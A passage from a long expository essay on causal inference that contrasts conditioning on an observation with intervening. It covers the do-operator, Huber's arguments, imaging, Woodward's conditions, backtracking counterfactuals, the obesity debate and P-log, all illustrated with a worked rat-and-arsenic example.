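The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in the blog post *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, objects that there may be no such event as I. If a model's causes fully determine X, the model contains no possible event of setting X from outside, so there is nothing to condition on. The do-operator avoids this problem because it changes the equations and does not require the change to be a possible event. Dawid's regimes largely avoid it too, because they can be hypothetical. But anyone who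 adds a regime that never occurs must specify what would happen in it, because the observed probabilities do not determine that.

### Learning that the effect has been made true

In *Intervening is Conditioning*, Franz Huber argues for the same conclusion without adding an intervention variable. He appeals to Rudolf Carnap's *principle of total evidence*, that we should use everything we know when we assign a probability. Someone who observes X = x learns that it is true, while someone who intervenes also learns that it is true because someone made it true.

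Huber works with structural equations. He calls the variables that have an equation, such as arsenic and death, *endogenous*, and the background factors without one *exogenous*. A full list of the exogenous values, u, is a *context*, and in a model without loops the context determines everything else. Huber says that a person who makes X = x true should condition on X = x and also on still being in the same context, whichever one that is. Since the person does not know the context, they average over all of them:

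P(y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(y | x, u) × P(u)

Ordinary conditioning can be written in almost the same way:

P(y | X = x) = Σ P(y | x, u) × P(u | x)

The second formula updates the weights on the contexts, because x is more probable in some contexts than in others. The first keeps the prior weights, so holding the context fixed means not treating the effect as evidence about the context.

For the rat, U₁ determines whether it takes the bait, and U₂ determines whether it would survive if poisoned and whether it would survive if not. Together, these give six kinds of context.

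| | Dies anyway (0.01) | Dies only if poisoned (0.79) | Survives either way (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the bait (0.4) | 0.004, dies | 0.316, dies | 0.08, lives |
| Leaves the bait (0.6) | 0.006, dies | 0.474, lives | 0.12, lives |

Huber's formula requires the probability of arsenic given death in each context. In the three contexts where the rat lives, death has probability zero, so this conditional probability is undefined. Those contexts have a total probability of 0.674. Leaving them out and rescaling the rest would give 0.32 / 0.326, or 0.98, which is the probability of arsenic for a rat found dead.

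Huber notices that conditional probabilities can be undefined and says that one can always consult the causal model. In the model, killing a rat that left the bait uneaten and would have lived changes only whether it is alive. Filling in the missing values this way gives the right answer, 0.4. But consulting the model means replacing the equation for death and keeping the equation for arsenic, which is what the do-operator does. The probabilities alone cannot supply the missing values, because another set of equations could match the model's in all six contexts and still imply that killing a rat that would have lived changes what it has eaten.

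Huber also gives a version that averages over the parents of X instead of the whole context. The only observed parent of death is arsenic, so we weight each possible diet by its prior:

P(arsenic | do(death)) = 1 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.4

Every term is now well defined, but to use the formula we must already know that arsenic is a parent of death. If we thought the arrow ran from death to arsenic, death would have no parents to average over, and the formula would reduce to P(arsenic | death) = 0.98.

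The division into exogenous and endogenous variables, which Huber claims is the only causal assumption his main formula needs, is already a substantial one. In the drug example, correctly classing sex as background gives a recovery rate of 0.4 for patients who have to take the drug. Wrongly classing blood pressure after treatment as background would also give 0.4, when the correct figure is 0.5, and nothing in the formula would reveal the mistake. Huber's argument shows that intervening need not conflict with the principle of total evidence, but it still relies on causal assumptions to choose what to hold fixed and to identify the contexts where the effect would not otherwise have happened.

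### Moving worlds instead of discarding them

In 1976, the philosopher David Lewis described a different rule of belief change, called *imaging*. Conditioning discards the worlds in which a supposition is false, while imaging moves the probability of each such world to the nearest world in which the supposition is true. If the supposition is that the rat is dead, the probability of a world where it ate arsenic and survived moves to a world where it ate arsenic and died.

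| Possible world | Prior | After conditioning on death | After imaging on death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats arsenic, dies | 0.32 | 0.98 | 0.32 + 0.08 = 0.4 |
| Eats arsenic, survives | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Eats no arsenic, dies | 0.006 | 0.02 | 0.006 + 0.594 = 0.6 |
| Eats no arsenic, survives | 0.594 | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning keeps the ratio between the probabilities of the two remaining worlds, 0.32 to 0.006. Imaging changes that ratio but moves no probability from "no arsenic" to "arsenic". The total probability of each diet therefore stays the same, so under imaging the death is no evidence about what the rat ate.

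That result depends on which worlds count as near. Unpoisoned rats rarely die in this example, so someone might say that the nearest world in which a living, unpoisoned rat is dead is one where it was poisoned. Imaging would then move the 0.594 into the first row and give arsenic a probability of 0.994. For imaging to match an intervention, nearness has to follow the causal graph, so that everything that is not a descendant of death stays as it was and the descendants change as their equations require. Huber's *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*, an earlier version of his paper, shows that an intervention in a causal model without loops is imaging in this sense, because it moves the probability of each context from the world produced by the original equations to the one produced by the altered equations.

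Huber also claims, in his title, that both are a form of conditioning. To support this, he starts from a larger set of worlds, including those that violate the model's equations. Someone who intervenes learns that the actual world obeys the altered equations, and conditions on that. This gives the same probabilities as imaging only if the altered equations are equally likely to hold in every context. In the barn example, the chance of someone shooting the rat must not depend on what it ate, so this approach too assumes that the shot and the arsenic are independent. Huber himself remarks that without causal assumptions there is no difference between being true and being made true.

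Schwarz, developing a point made by Reuben Stern, gives a numerical example in which conditioning on an intervention and imaging give different probabilities. The same numbers can be applied to the rat. Suppose a reasoner thinks the barn is equally likely to be one of two kinds. In the first kind, a rat eats arsenic with probability 0.9 and someone shoots it with probability 0.9, independently. In the second kind, both probabilities are 0.1. The overall probability that the rat ate arsenic is then 0.5. Learning that someone shot the rat raises the probability of the first kind of barn to 0.9, and so raises the probability of arsenic to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, whereas imaging on the rat's death leaves it at 0.5.

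Arsenic and the shot are independent in each kind of barn, but they are correlated for someone who doesn't know which kind it is. A bystander who hears about the shot should move to 0.82, because the news is evidence about the barn, but someone working out what a shot would change should stay at 0.5. Dawid's decision to give regimes no probability helps here, because a regime without a probability cannot be evidence about which kind of barn it is.

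### Revising beliefs and updating them

In 1991 the computer scientists Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon made a similar distinction without using probabilities. They separated *revision*, which corrects beliefs about a world that has stayed the same, from *update*, which adjusts beliefs to a world that has changed. In their example, we know that either a book or a magazine is on the floor, but not both. If someone reports that the book is on the floor, we should conclude that the magazine is not. If we instead send a robot to put the book on the floor, we should conclude nothing about the magazine, because it may already have been there.

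Finding the rat dead calls for a revision, in which we look for the worlds that best fit our old beliefs as a whole. When the news is compatible with those beliefs, we just discard the worlds that conflict with the news, as in conditioning. Shooting the rat calls for an update, in which we change each world we thought possible as little as the news requires and collect the results, as in imaging.

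The match is imperfect because changing "as little as the news requires" can be read as changing as few facts as possible. On that reading, someone could turn on a sprinkler and the pavement would stay dry. An update needs causal rules for what follows from a change, as well as a list of what stays the same.

Observation and intervention also differ in which events they can apply to. One can condition on any event with positive probability, including one that joins two possibilities with "or", such as the rat either eating arsenic or dying. It is less clear what intervening to make this true would mean, since there are several ways to do so. Huber reports that Pearl tried to extend the do-operator to such cases in 2017 and concluded that this requires more structure than a causal model contains.

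### Is a separate operator worth keeping?

Lattimore and Rohde (2019), in *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule*, show how to avoid the do-operator when the probabilities have to be learned from data. They draw the causal graph once for the cases already observed and again for a new case in which someone intervenes, deleting the arrows into the variable that the intervention sets. They then give the two graphs the same unknown parameters for every other variable and apply Bayes' rule to both graphs together. For a shot rat, we could estimate how often rats eat arsenic from the records of earlier rats and apply that rate to the new rat. We could not apply the rates at which poisoned and unpoisoned rats die, because the bullet kills the new rat whether or not it ate arsenic.

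They test the method on invented records of 850 patients, which cover two treatments and a third variable and show Simpson's paradox. For each treatment, the table gives the probability of a good outcome if everyone received it. The Bayesian figures assume uniform priors.

| Role of the third variable | Method | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes both treatment and outcome | do-calculus | 0.438 | 0.636 |
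| | Bayes' rule | 0.439 | 0.630 |
| Is an effect of the treatment | do-calculus | 0.556 | 0.540 |
| | Bayes' rule | 0.555 | 0.539 |

The small gaps between the methods come from the priors and shrink as the data grow. The large difference is between the two causal stories, which lead to opposite treatment recommendations from identical records, whichever method the analyst uses. The Bayesian model's causal content comes from the decision about which parameters the two graphs share.

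The Bayesian approach also gives an answer when an unobserved common cause makes a treatment's effect impossible to calculate from observation, but Lattimore and Rohde warn that this answer depends on the prior even with unlimited data. They grant that the do-calculus has simpler graphs and is complete, meaning that if its rules cannot turn a question about an intervention into one about observed probabilities, no method can without further assumptions. It also led to results such as Pearl's formula for smoking and tar. Lattimore and Rohde could reproduce that formula with Bayes' rule, but only after rewriting the model in a way they call "distinctly Pearlian", and they had no systematic method for finding such rewritings.

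Pearl and Dawid have argued directly about the notation. In 2020 Dawid credited Pearl with pioneering intervention variables and wrote that Pearl had quickly abandoned them for reasons Dawid found obscure. Pearl (2022) replied in *Causation and decision* that F adds clutter because the graph's arrows already contain the information needed to attach it. Pearl also thinks that people judge the direction of an arrow by asking which variable "listens to" which, or where the variation in a variable comes from, rather than by imagining interventions. He says that after 37 years of working with Dawid's notation, he still cannot look at a list of independence statements and be sure that nothing is missing, whereas he can tell whether a graph represents what he knows.

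Dawid (2022) replies that Pearl has the order wrong. Dawid starts with a graph that already includes regime indicators, rather than adding them to an observational graph. In his view, Pearl's graphs include them implicitly, because Pearl assumes that each variable depends on its parents in the same way whether someone set those parents or nature did. Drawing the indicators makes that assumption visible, and so easier to question. It also lets an analyst leave out interventions that make no sense.

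Pearl and Dawid disagree less about calculation than their tone suggests. Pearl accepts that regime indicators can do everything the do-calculus can. He objects that they can't express counterfactuals about particular cases, such as whether this rat would have lived if nobody had shot it. Dawid thinks structural equations are unnecessary for predicting the results of actions and give ambiguous answers to counterfactual questions. He is willing to describe causal inference as predicting what would happen under a hypothetical future intervention. *Causal inference* (2019), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, likewise treats a causal model as a predictive model conditional on someone applying a treatment.

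Both notations give the same answer for the shot rat, and both need someone to supply the direction of the arrow. The do-operator is more convenient when the graph is settled and the analyst wants to know what can be calculated from it. An intervention variable is better when it is unclear whether a real action fits the model, because the analyst has to specify the action and what else it affects.

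The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued that the effect of obesity on mortality is undefined, because it depends on whether people lose weight through diet or exercise. Pearl answered on his blog that do(obesity = x) does not depend on the method, since it refers to a hypothetical, minimal intervention. That makes the expression well defined in a model, but a doctor has to prescribe either diet or exercise. Heckerman and Shachter would relate the claim about obesity to the decisions available. In their example of a gas in a cylinder with a movable top, placing weights on the top sets the pressure and the volume follows, while fixing the top in place sets the volume and the pressure follows. Someone can do only one of these at a time, and their choice determines which variable counts as the cause.

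## When bringing about an effect does change beliefs about its causes

Shooting the rat left the probability of arsenic at 0.4, but that probability could have changed if any one of five facts had been different. The shooter paid no attention to what the rat had eaten. The bullet always killed, and it had no effect on the rat's diet. Nobody had looked at the rat beforehand, and nobody doubted that the causal arrow runs from arsenic to death.

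### Woodward's conditions

The philosopher James Woodward has tried to say exactly which acts qualify as interventions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, he defines an intervention I on a variable X with respect to a second variable Y, because the usual reason for intervening is to find out whether X causes Y. The act I must meet four conditions:

- I alone determines X, so X's usual causes lose their influence.
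- I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
- Nothing that affects Y by a route bypassing X is a cause of I.
- I leaves the other causes of Y as they were, apart from any on the path from I through X to Y.

If Y still changes when all four conditions hold, only X can have changed it. In the example of the shot rat, X is the rat's death and Y is whether it ate arsenic. Dying does not make rats eat arsenic, so a shot that meets the conditions cannot change the probability that the rat ate any.

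Pearl's definition requires an intervention on X to leave every other mechanism intact, including whatever connects X to its effects. Woodward thinks it is circular to use this definition to explain what it is for X to cause Y, because we would have to know how X affects Y to recognise an intervention on X. His own conditions do not mention the relation between X and Y, so an experimenter can check them before knowing whether X causes Y. They do mention other causal relations, so Woodward accepts that they cannot reduce causation to something non-causal.

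The conditions also do not require a person to act, or to act freely. In 1993, Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. Woodward's counterexample is an experimenter who reads the air pressure and freely chooses to set a barometer's needle to match it. The needle's position still predicts storms, although moving it does not cause them. The choice is free, but it still depends on the air pressure, which causes the storms.

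### An act that responds to the cause

A farmer who shoots rats that look ill is in the same position as the experimenter with the barometer. Suppose the farmer shoots half of the rats that have eaten arsenic and 5% of the others, and the shot always kills. Someone who hears that the farmer has shot a rat should then raise the probability of arsenic to

0.4 × 0.5 / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05) = 0.2 / 0.23, or about 0.87.

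The farmer's decision to fire is evidence of arsenic because he is ten times as likely to shoot a rat that has eaten poison as one that hasn't. The death adds no further evidence, since the bullet would have killed the rat whatever it had eaten. If the farmer instead saved bullets by leaving poisoned rats to die, the shot would be evidence against arsenic. For example, if he shot 5% of poisoned rats and half of the others, the probability of arsenic after a shot would be about 0.06.

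The do-operator still gives 0.4 in both cases, because P(arsenic | do(death)) describes a death that nothing about the rat's diet helped to bring about. That is the right figure for a rat that someone picks to shoot without regard to its condition, and the wrong one for a rat that this farmer chose. A bystander who had seen the same symptoms as the farmer would learn nothing more from the shot, because the symptoms are the only link between the poison and the decision. (Philosophers disagree about whether people should treat their own choices as evidence in this way.)

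Randomisation removes the link between the farmer's decision to fire and whether the rat was poisoned. If a coin decides whether the farmer fires, a shot is as probable for a poisoned rat as for any other, so its likelihood ratio is one. A device that fired at 5% of rats would work as well as a fair coin, provided the 5% was the same whatever the rat had eaten. The coin flip in a drug trial works the same way, even for causes of taking the drug that nobody has thought of.

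Even when a coin flip decides whether an act happens, the act can have effects other than the one being studied. In another of Woodward's examples, an experimenter gives patients a drug that has no effect on their illness, but being treated makes them feel better and helps them recover. Patients who take the drug therefore recover more often than those who don't, even if a coin flip decided who got it. In addition to randomizing, trials deal with this by giving the other patients a dummy pill.

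### An act that works through the cause

Someone who kills a rat by feeding it arsenic has brought about its death, and the probability that the rat ate arsenic is 1. This is an intervention on arsenic, which then causes the death. It is not an intervention on death, because the feeding affects what the rat eats without first killing it.

The invariance result still holds for this act if we apply it to the right variable, which is arsenic. Setting that variable should not change beliefs about its causes. Feeding the rat arsenic gives no information about whether it would have found the bait and eaten it unaided, so the probability of that remains 0.4.

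The word "kill" describes a result but not a method, so a report that someone killed a rat leaves open which variable they set. Suppose half of the people who kill rats shoot them without regard to diet, and the other half use arsenic. The report alone then raises the probability of arsenic from 0.4 to 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7. To use the do-operator correctly, one has to know enough about the method to say which variable in the graph the act sets.

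### An act that only shifts the odds

In the example so far, the bullet has always killed, so the shot is a *hard* intervention, which fixes a variable completely. A *soft* intervention shifts the chances of a variable's values but leaves its usual causes some influence. Many real treatments are soft. *On the Interpretation of do(x)* (Pearl, 2019) gives the example of diets for lowering cholesterol. Some diets may determine a person's cholesterol level, while others affect it only probabilistically, and some have side effects.

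Suppose a coin decides whether to fire the earlier bullet that kills nine times in ten. If the rat dies after the shot, the probability of arsenic is 0.42, as before. If it survives, the probability is

0.4 × 0.02 / (0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.099) = 0.008 / 0.0674, or about 0.12.

If the bullet fails, the rat's survival is as informative as that of a rat nobody shot at, because a failed bullet doesn't affect the rat. A death becomes less informative as the bullet becomes more reliable.

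| Chance that the bullet kills | Probability of arsenic if the rat dies | Probability of arsenic if it survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.40 | no survivors |

The top row is ordinary observation and the bottom row is a hard intervention, so the two are the ends of a scale.

In every row, learning that someone has fired, but not whether the rat died, leaves the probability of arsenic at 0.4. For example, with the bullet that kills nine times in ten, 93% of rats die and 7% live. The probability of arsenic is 0.42 for rats that die and 0.12 for rats that live, and the weighted average is 0.4. A soft intervention therefore gives no evidence about the causes until we learn its result. The same is true of a trial in which researchers assign prescriptions by coin flip but patients decide whether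 to take the pills. Patients with and without a prescription are comparable, but those who took the pills may differ in many ways from those who did not.

### A rat already seen alive

Suppose someone sees the rat alive at the end of the day and then shoots it. Seeing it alive lowers the probability of arsenic from 0.4 to 0.12, and shooting the rat doesn't change that. Interventions leave causes at their prior probability, which here means the probability just before the act, given everything the person had already learned. It would therefore be a mistake to return to 0.4.

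It helps to treat "dies during the day" and "is dead that night" as separate variables. The person observed the first and set the second by shooting the rat in the evening. Using one variable for both and deleting its factor is a mistake, because it discards the observation too. The mistake is easy to make because people who shoot a rat have usually noticed it moving. The figure of 0.4 applies to someone who fires at a rat in a dark corner without knowing whether it is still alive.

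Combining what has happened with a supposed intervention is also how causal models handle a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, set out Pearl's procedure in three steps:

1. *Abduction*: use the evidence to update the probabilities of the background factors.
2. *Action*: replace the equation for the variable in question.
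3. *Prediction*: calculate the result from the new equation and the updated background.

For example, would a rat that lived through the day have died if someone had fed it arsenic? In the earlier table of contexts, the probability that a rat lives is 0.674, and the probability that it lives but would have died if poisoned is 0.474. The answer is 0.474 / 0.674, or about 0.70. This is lower than the 0.8 for a rat we know nothing about, because having lived is some evidence that the rat can tolerate the poison.

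### Supposing that the past was different

In counterfactuals of this kind, supposing an effect never changes our beliefs about its causes. If a rat is alive and we ask what it would have eaten had someone shot it, the probability of arsenic stays at 0.12. But people also reason from a supposed effect back to its causes, as in "if this rat had been dead this morning, it would have been because it found the bait". This is called a *backtracking counterfactual*.

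According to von Kügelgen and colleagues, something in a deterministic world could have turned out differently only if a law had failed or the starting conditions had been different. Pearl's method takes the first option, changing the laws by replacing an equation and keeping the background factors, while backtracking keeps the equations and changes the background factors.

Their example has three variables, each with its own background factor:

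X = U_X, Y = X + U_Y, Z = X + Y + U_Z

Suppose we observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2. The background factors must then be 1, 1 and −1. If someone had set Y to 3, X would still have been 1 and Z would have been 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. If Y had instead reached 3 through its usual causes, then X or U_Y, or both, must have been different. Raising U_Y to 2 gives the same values of X and Z as the intervention, while raising X to 2 makes Z equal 4. Splitting the increase equally between X and U_Y makes X equal 1.5 and Z equal 3.5.

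To choose between these, von Kügelgen and colleagues add a probability distribution over how the background might have differed, usually one that favours small changes. If changes to X and to U_Y are equally likely, the most probable answer is the equal split. The table's averages for someone with no other evidence are based on an assumed normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 for each background factor.

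| What we know or suppose | X | Z |
|---|---|---|
| We observe Y = 3 and know nothing else | 1.5 on average | 4.5 on average |
| Someone sets Y to 3 and we know nothing else | 0 on average | 3 on average |
| We saw 1, 2, 2 and suppose that someone had set Y to 3 | 1 | 3 |
| We saw 1, 2, 2 and suppose that Y had come out as 3 | 1.5 most probably | 3.5 most probably |

A simpler distribution is enough for the rat. Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp proposed in 2015 that each background factor keeps its actual value with some probability and is otherwise drawn afresh. For a rat seen alive, this gives a probability of about 0.98 that it would have eaten arsenic if it had died in the ordinary way, as long as the probability of keeping the old values is below 1. The probability of arsenic is the same for a rat that someone actually finds dead. Supposing a death and backtracking to its causes is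 therefore much like observing one, whereas supposing that the rat was shot leaves the probability of arsenic at 0.12.

Backtracking also resembles observation in that it can fail to distinguish between causal structures. Von Kügelgen and colleagues compare three models: in one Y copies X, in another X copies Y, and in the third both copy a common cause. All three imply the same answer to every backtracking question, but different answers to questions about interventions.

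One difficulty is deciding how much of the past may change. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) objects that full backtracking may revise factors that have nothing to do with bringing about the supposition. In the three-variable example, U_Z can also change, even though changing it does not help make Y equal 3. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) offers a way to limit such changes by specifying which variables must keep their actual values. Holding enough of them fixed rules out backtracking, and releasing them allows it again.

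Woodward, whom von Kügelgen and colleagues quote, thinks that both kinds of counterfactual are legitimate and answer different questions. Backtracking suits diagnosis, where we want to know what must have gone wrong for a symptom to appear. It would give the wrong answer if we asked whether one thing causes another. For example, if the barometer had read low, there would probably have been a storm, but the reading would not have caused it.

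### When the direction of the arrow is in doubt

The invariance result applies to a known graph. If someone is unsure of the graph, an intervention can change their beliefs about which variables are causes.

*Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference* (Ortega and Braun, 2013) analyzes a device with a green light and a red light. A hidden mechanism makes the lights tend to match. Either green controls red or red controls green, each with prior probability 1/2. The controlling light is on half the time, and the other light matches it three times in four.

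Seeing both lights on does not help determine which light controls the other. The probability of seeing this is 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 whether green controls red or red controls green. Each direction therefore keeps its probability of 1/2, and no number of further observations would change that.

Now suppose someone switches the green light on and sees that the red one is lit. If green controls red, this had a probability of 3/4. If red controls green, the switch had no effect on the red light, which was on with its usual probability of 1/2. The posterior probability that green controls red is therefore

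(3/4 × 1/2) / (3/4 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 3/5.

If the red light had been off, the probability would have fallen to 1/3. As with the soft intervention, the evidence comes from what follows the press, not from the press itself. One press gives only weak evidence, but the evidence accumulates over repeated presses. Ortega and Braun simulated a program that repeatedly chose one of the two hypotheses at random, in proportion to its current probability, and intervened on the light that the hypothesis called for. In ten runs with each direction as the true one, the program came to identify the direction with high confidence.

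Herlau (2022), in *Probability trees and the value of a single intervention*, gives the general formula for two variables. After someone sets X to x and observes y,

P(X → Y | do(x), y) = P(y | x) × P(X → Y) / [P(y | x) × P(X → Y) + P(y) × P(Y → X)]

The intervention is informative when P(y | x) differs from P(y), that is, when observing x would have changed the probability of y.

The formula also works for a rival graph in which a common cause explains the correlation, since setting X does not affect Y there either. In the pest controller example, each visit brings both a harmless bait and a deadly trap. Someone who thinks this story and the one in which arsenic kills are equally likely could feed arsenic to a rat on a randomly chosen day. If the rat dies, the probability that arsenic kills rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.326), or about 0.71. If it lives, the probability falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.674),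 or about 0.23. Three deaths in three such tests would raise the probability to about 0.94.

Herlau also calculates in advance how informative an intervention should be. The measure is the average shift in the odds towards the true direction, in bits, where one bit doubles the odds. Switching on the green light gives about 0.2 bits. For distinguishing arsenic → death from death → arsenic, feeding a rat arsenic gives about 0.7 bits, and shooting a rat and then examining its stomach gives about 1.8. Shooting is more informative because, if death caused arsenic, nearly every dead rat would contain it.

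Shooting a rat is therefore the better experiment when we don't know the graph, even though it would tell us nothing about the rat's diet if we already knew the graph. Someone who gives the two arrows equal probability should assign probability 0.69 to finding arsenic in a shot rat, the average of 0.4 and 0.98. The invariance result holds for each graph in which arsenic is not an effect of death, but not for a mixture that includes a graph where it is.

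In Herlau's simulations with larger random problems, choosing the intervention with the highest expected gain produced about twice as much evidence as choosing at random. The calculation assumes that observation alone can never favour one causal direction over the other, an assumption Herlau calls "not innocent". Some methods infer direction from observations by assuming that natural mechanisms tend to be simple. These methods can't determine the direction for Ortega and Braun's lights because the probabilities are the same in both directions.

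### Whether anyone can set obesity

All of these cases assume that we can say what setting a variable would amount to, and the dispute about obesity is about that assumption. In *Does obesity shorten life?*, Hernán and Taubman (2008) object to studies that compare the mortality of obese and thinner people without specifying which interventions on body mass index (weight divided by the square of height) they are comparing. They argue that these studies violate *consistency* because the effect may depend on how the index is changed. Consistency requires that someone who happens to have a certain value would have had the same outcome if an intervention had given them that value.

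Woodward's conditions help explain the worry. Exercise can lower a person's weight, but it may also strengthen the heart and so affect mortality by a route that bypasses weight. A wasting illness also lowers weight, and it kills people by other routes. Neither therefore counts as an intervention on weight with respect to mortality.

The difference matters in studies of weight loss. In *Intentional Weight Loss and All-Cause Mortality*, Kritchevsky, Beavers and colleagues (2015) note that obesity is associated with higher mortality, but that observational studies typically link weight loss to higher mortality too. To separate the effect of deliberate weight loss from these associations, they collected 15 trials that had randomly assigned people to lose weight or not. Random assignment prevents illness from affecting who is in which group. But the trials used lifestyle programmes, which can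 affect health in other ways, so they do not isolate the effect of weight.

In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl (2018) replies that Hernán and Taubman confuse supposing that a person's obesity has a certain value with the means of making it true. He illustrates a minimal intervention by imagining "Lady Nature" adding a small amount of fat to a particular muscle, changing nothing else, and letting the body respond. In his view, the effect exists even though no doctor can do this.

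Pearl compares obesity to the air pressure in a tyre. Nobody can change the pressure without changing the volume, temperature or amount of gas, yet we can still ask how pressure affects the bumpiness of a ride. By Hernán and Taubman's standard, blood pressure would also have no well-defined effect on any organ, even though doctors routinely measure it. Pearl also says that consistency follows from the definition of a counterfactual in a structural model, so it is not an assumption that a study could violate.

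Hernán was not persuaded. Pearl quotes him as writing in 2016 that because different interventions often give different estimates, it is unclear whether structural models are "always scientifically meaningful". The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele raised the related problem that for a town to have been cooler yesterday, the wind, the air pressure and the weather in neighbouring towns might all have had to be different. This is backtracking, or reasoning from a changed effect to changes in its causes, and Pearl replies that the do-operator changes only the temperature.

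In his 2019 paper, Pearl turns to what such an effect could be used for if no one can carry out the intervention. If a treatment I affects an outcome Y only through X, then

E(Y | do(I)) = Σ P(x | do(I)) × E(Y | do(x))

where E is the expected value and the sum runs over the values of X. The effect of X thus limits what any treatment can achieve by changing X. If smoking did not affect cancer, for instance, cigarette taxes could not reduce cancer by reducing smoking. Researchers can sometimes test a claim about do(x) indirectly, too. When a treatment that they can randomise works through X, they can calculate the treatment's effect from observational data and the graph, and compare it with the result of a trial. A mismatch would show that something in the model was wrong.

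Pearl goes too far when he says that if obesity had no effect on anything we care about, we should refuse a drug that reduces it. The drug might still be worth taking for some other benefit, because his formula rules out only benefits that come through weight loss. The formula also cannot give the total effect of a diet or an exercise programme, which is what patients and doctors usually need to know.

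Pearl also concedes that body mass index is only a rough proxy for obesity, which would take many measurements to describe fully. This supports part of Hernán and Taubman's case, since they were arguing about studies of the index. Two people with the same index can differ in how much fat they carry and where. Even an all-powerful experimenter asked to lower someone's index by five points would have to choose which tissue to remove, and that choice could affect how long the person lived. Woodward suggests that an intervention counts as possible if we can describe it coherently and work out what would follow, even if we could not physically carry it out. Removing a stated amount of fat from a stated place meets that standard, but lowering the index meets it only if someone specifies how it would be done.

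## How logic programs and probability trees encode the distinction

Anyone who writes a causal model as a computer program has to specify exactly which parts of it an intervention switches off. Different ways of doing this sometimes give different results. P-log, the language for which Baral and colleagues wrote the rat example, handles interventions with rules of logic, whereas Pearl deletes arrows from a graph.

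### Answer sets

P-log extends Answer Set Prolog, in which a program is a list of rules of the form "head ← body". Anyone who believes the body of a rule must also believe its head. A rule without a body is a *fact*, and one without a head is a *constraint*, which rules out any set of beliefs in which its body holds.

The language has two kinds of negation. "¬death" means that the rat does not die, while "not death" means only that there is no reason to believe it dies. Under the rule ¬death ← not death, a reasoner therefore assumes that the rat lives unless there is reason to believe it dies.

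An *answer set* is a set of beliefs that satisfies every rule, contains no contradiction and includes nothing unnecessary. Baral and colleagues phrase the last condition as "Believe nothing you are not forced to believe." A program can have several answer sets. A program whose only rule is "arsenic or ¬arsenic" has two, {arsenic} and {¬arsenic}. P-log treats each answer set as a possible world.

P-log then adds *random attributes*, which are variables whose values chance decides, and statements of their causal probabilities. The rat program consists of these lines:

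- random(arsenic): chance decides whether the rat eats arsenic, unless someone deliberately fixes the answer.
- random(death): the same for whether it dies.
- pr(arsenic) = 0.4.
- pr(death |c arsenic) = 0.8: if the rat has eaten arsenic, the process that decides whether it dies kills it with probability 0.8. The "c" stands for "cause".
- pr(death |c ¬arsenic) = 0.01.

If a program gives no probabilities for some values of a random attribute, P-log treats those values as equally likely.

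### Running the rat program

To find the possible worlds, P-log translates the program into plain Answer Set Prolog. Four of the resulting rules matter for the rat's death:

1. death or ¬death ← not intervene(death). Unless someone has intervened on the death, the rat either dies or does not.
2. intervene(death) ← do(death). Bringing about the death counts as intervening on it.
3. death ← do(death). Bringing about the death makes it true.
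4. ← obs(death), not death. No world is acceptable if someone has observed the death and the world gives no reason to believe in it.

With no obs or do statement, only rule 1 and the matching rule for arsenic have any effect, and they produce the usual four worlds. Each world's weight is the product of the probabilities of its random choices. A person who finds the rat dead adds the line obs(death), and a person who shoots it adds do(death).

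| | After adding obs(death) | After adding do(death) |
|---|---|---|
| Why the rat is dead in every world | Rule 4 removes the other worlds | Rule 3 makes death true |
| Random choice in rule 1 | Still applies | Rule 2 switches it off |
| Weight of the world with arsenic | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.4 |
| Weight of the world without arsenic | 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 | 0.6 |
| Probability of arsenic after rescaling | 0.98 | 0.4 |

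After do(death), the death is no longer a random choice, so it contributes no factor to the weights.

One detail of the definition needs correcting. As printed, an attribute's stated probabilities no longer apply once someone has set it, but the default that treats values without stated probabilities as equally likely still does. In the rat example, death would then contribute a factor of 1/2 to both worlds. Rescaling cancels this factor there, but not in the Monty Hall problem, which Baral and colleagues also program.

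In that problem a contestant picks door 1 of three, and the host opens door 2, which is empty. The host may not open the contestant's door or the door with the prize. He therefore had to open door 2 if the prize is behind door 3, but would have opened it only half the time if the prize is behind door 1. Seeing him open door 2 gives door 3 a probability of 2/3. If someone forces door 2 open without regard to the prize, and it happens to be empty, the other two doors should be equally likely to hide the prize. With the unwanted default factors, do(open = 2) would also give door 3 a probability of 2/3. Baral and colleagues use no such factor in their calculations for the rat, so they evidently meant to leave it out.

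### Observations, facts and actions

Baral and colleagues prove that obs always agrees with conditional probability. For any program T that is *coherent*, which means roughly that its worlds reproduce the probabilities written in it, and any observation B whose probability is not zero,

P(A) in T with obs(B) added = P(A | B) in T

The proof relies on the fact that adding a constraint to an Answer Set Prolog program can remove answer sets but cannot create or alter any. The remaining worlds are therefore the worlds of T in which B holds, with their old weights. Adding up the weights of those in which A also holds, and dividing by the total weight of the remaining worlds, gives P(A and B) / P(B).

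Adding B as a plain fact can give a different answer. Another of their programs has a random attribute p with two equally likely values, y₁ and y₂, and two rules:

- q ← p = y₁
- ¬q ← not q

We can read p as which of two baits a rat ate, where y₁ is deadly and y₂ is harmless, and q as the rat's death. The constraint obs(q) keeps only worlds in which the existing rules already explain the death, so only the world with the deadly bait remains and that bait has probability 1. If we instead add q as a fact, the rat is dead whichever bait it ate, so both worlds remain and the deadly bait has probability 1/2.

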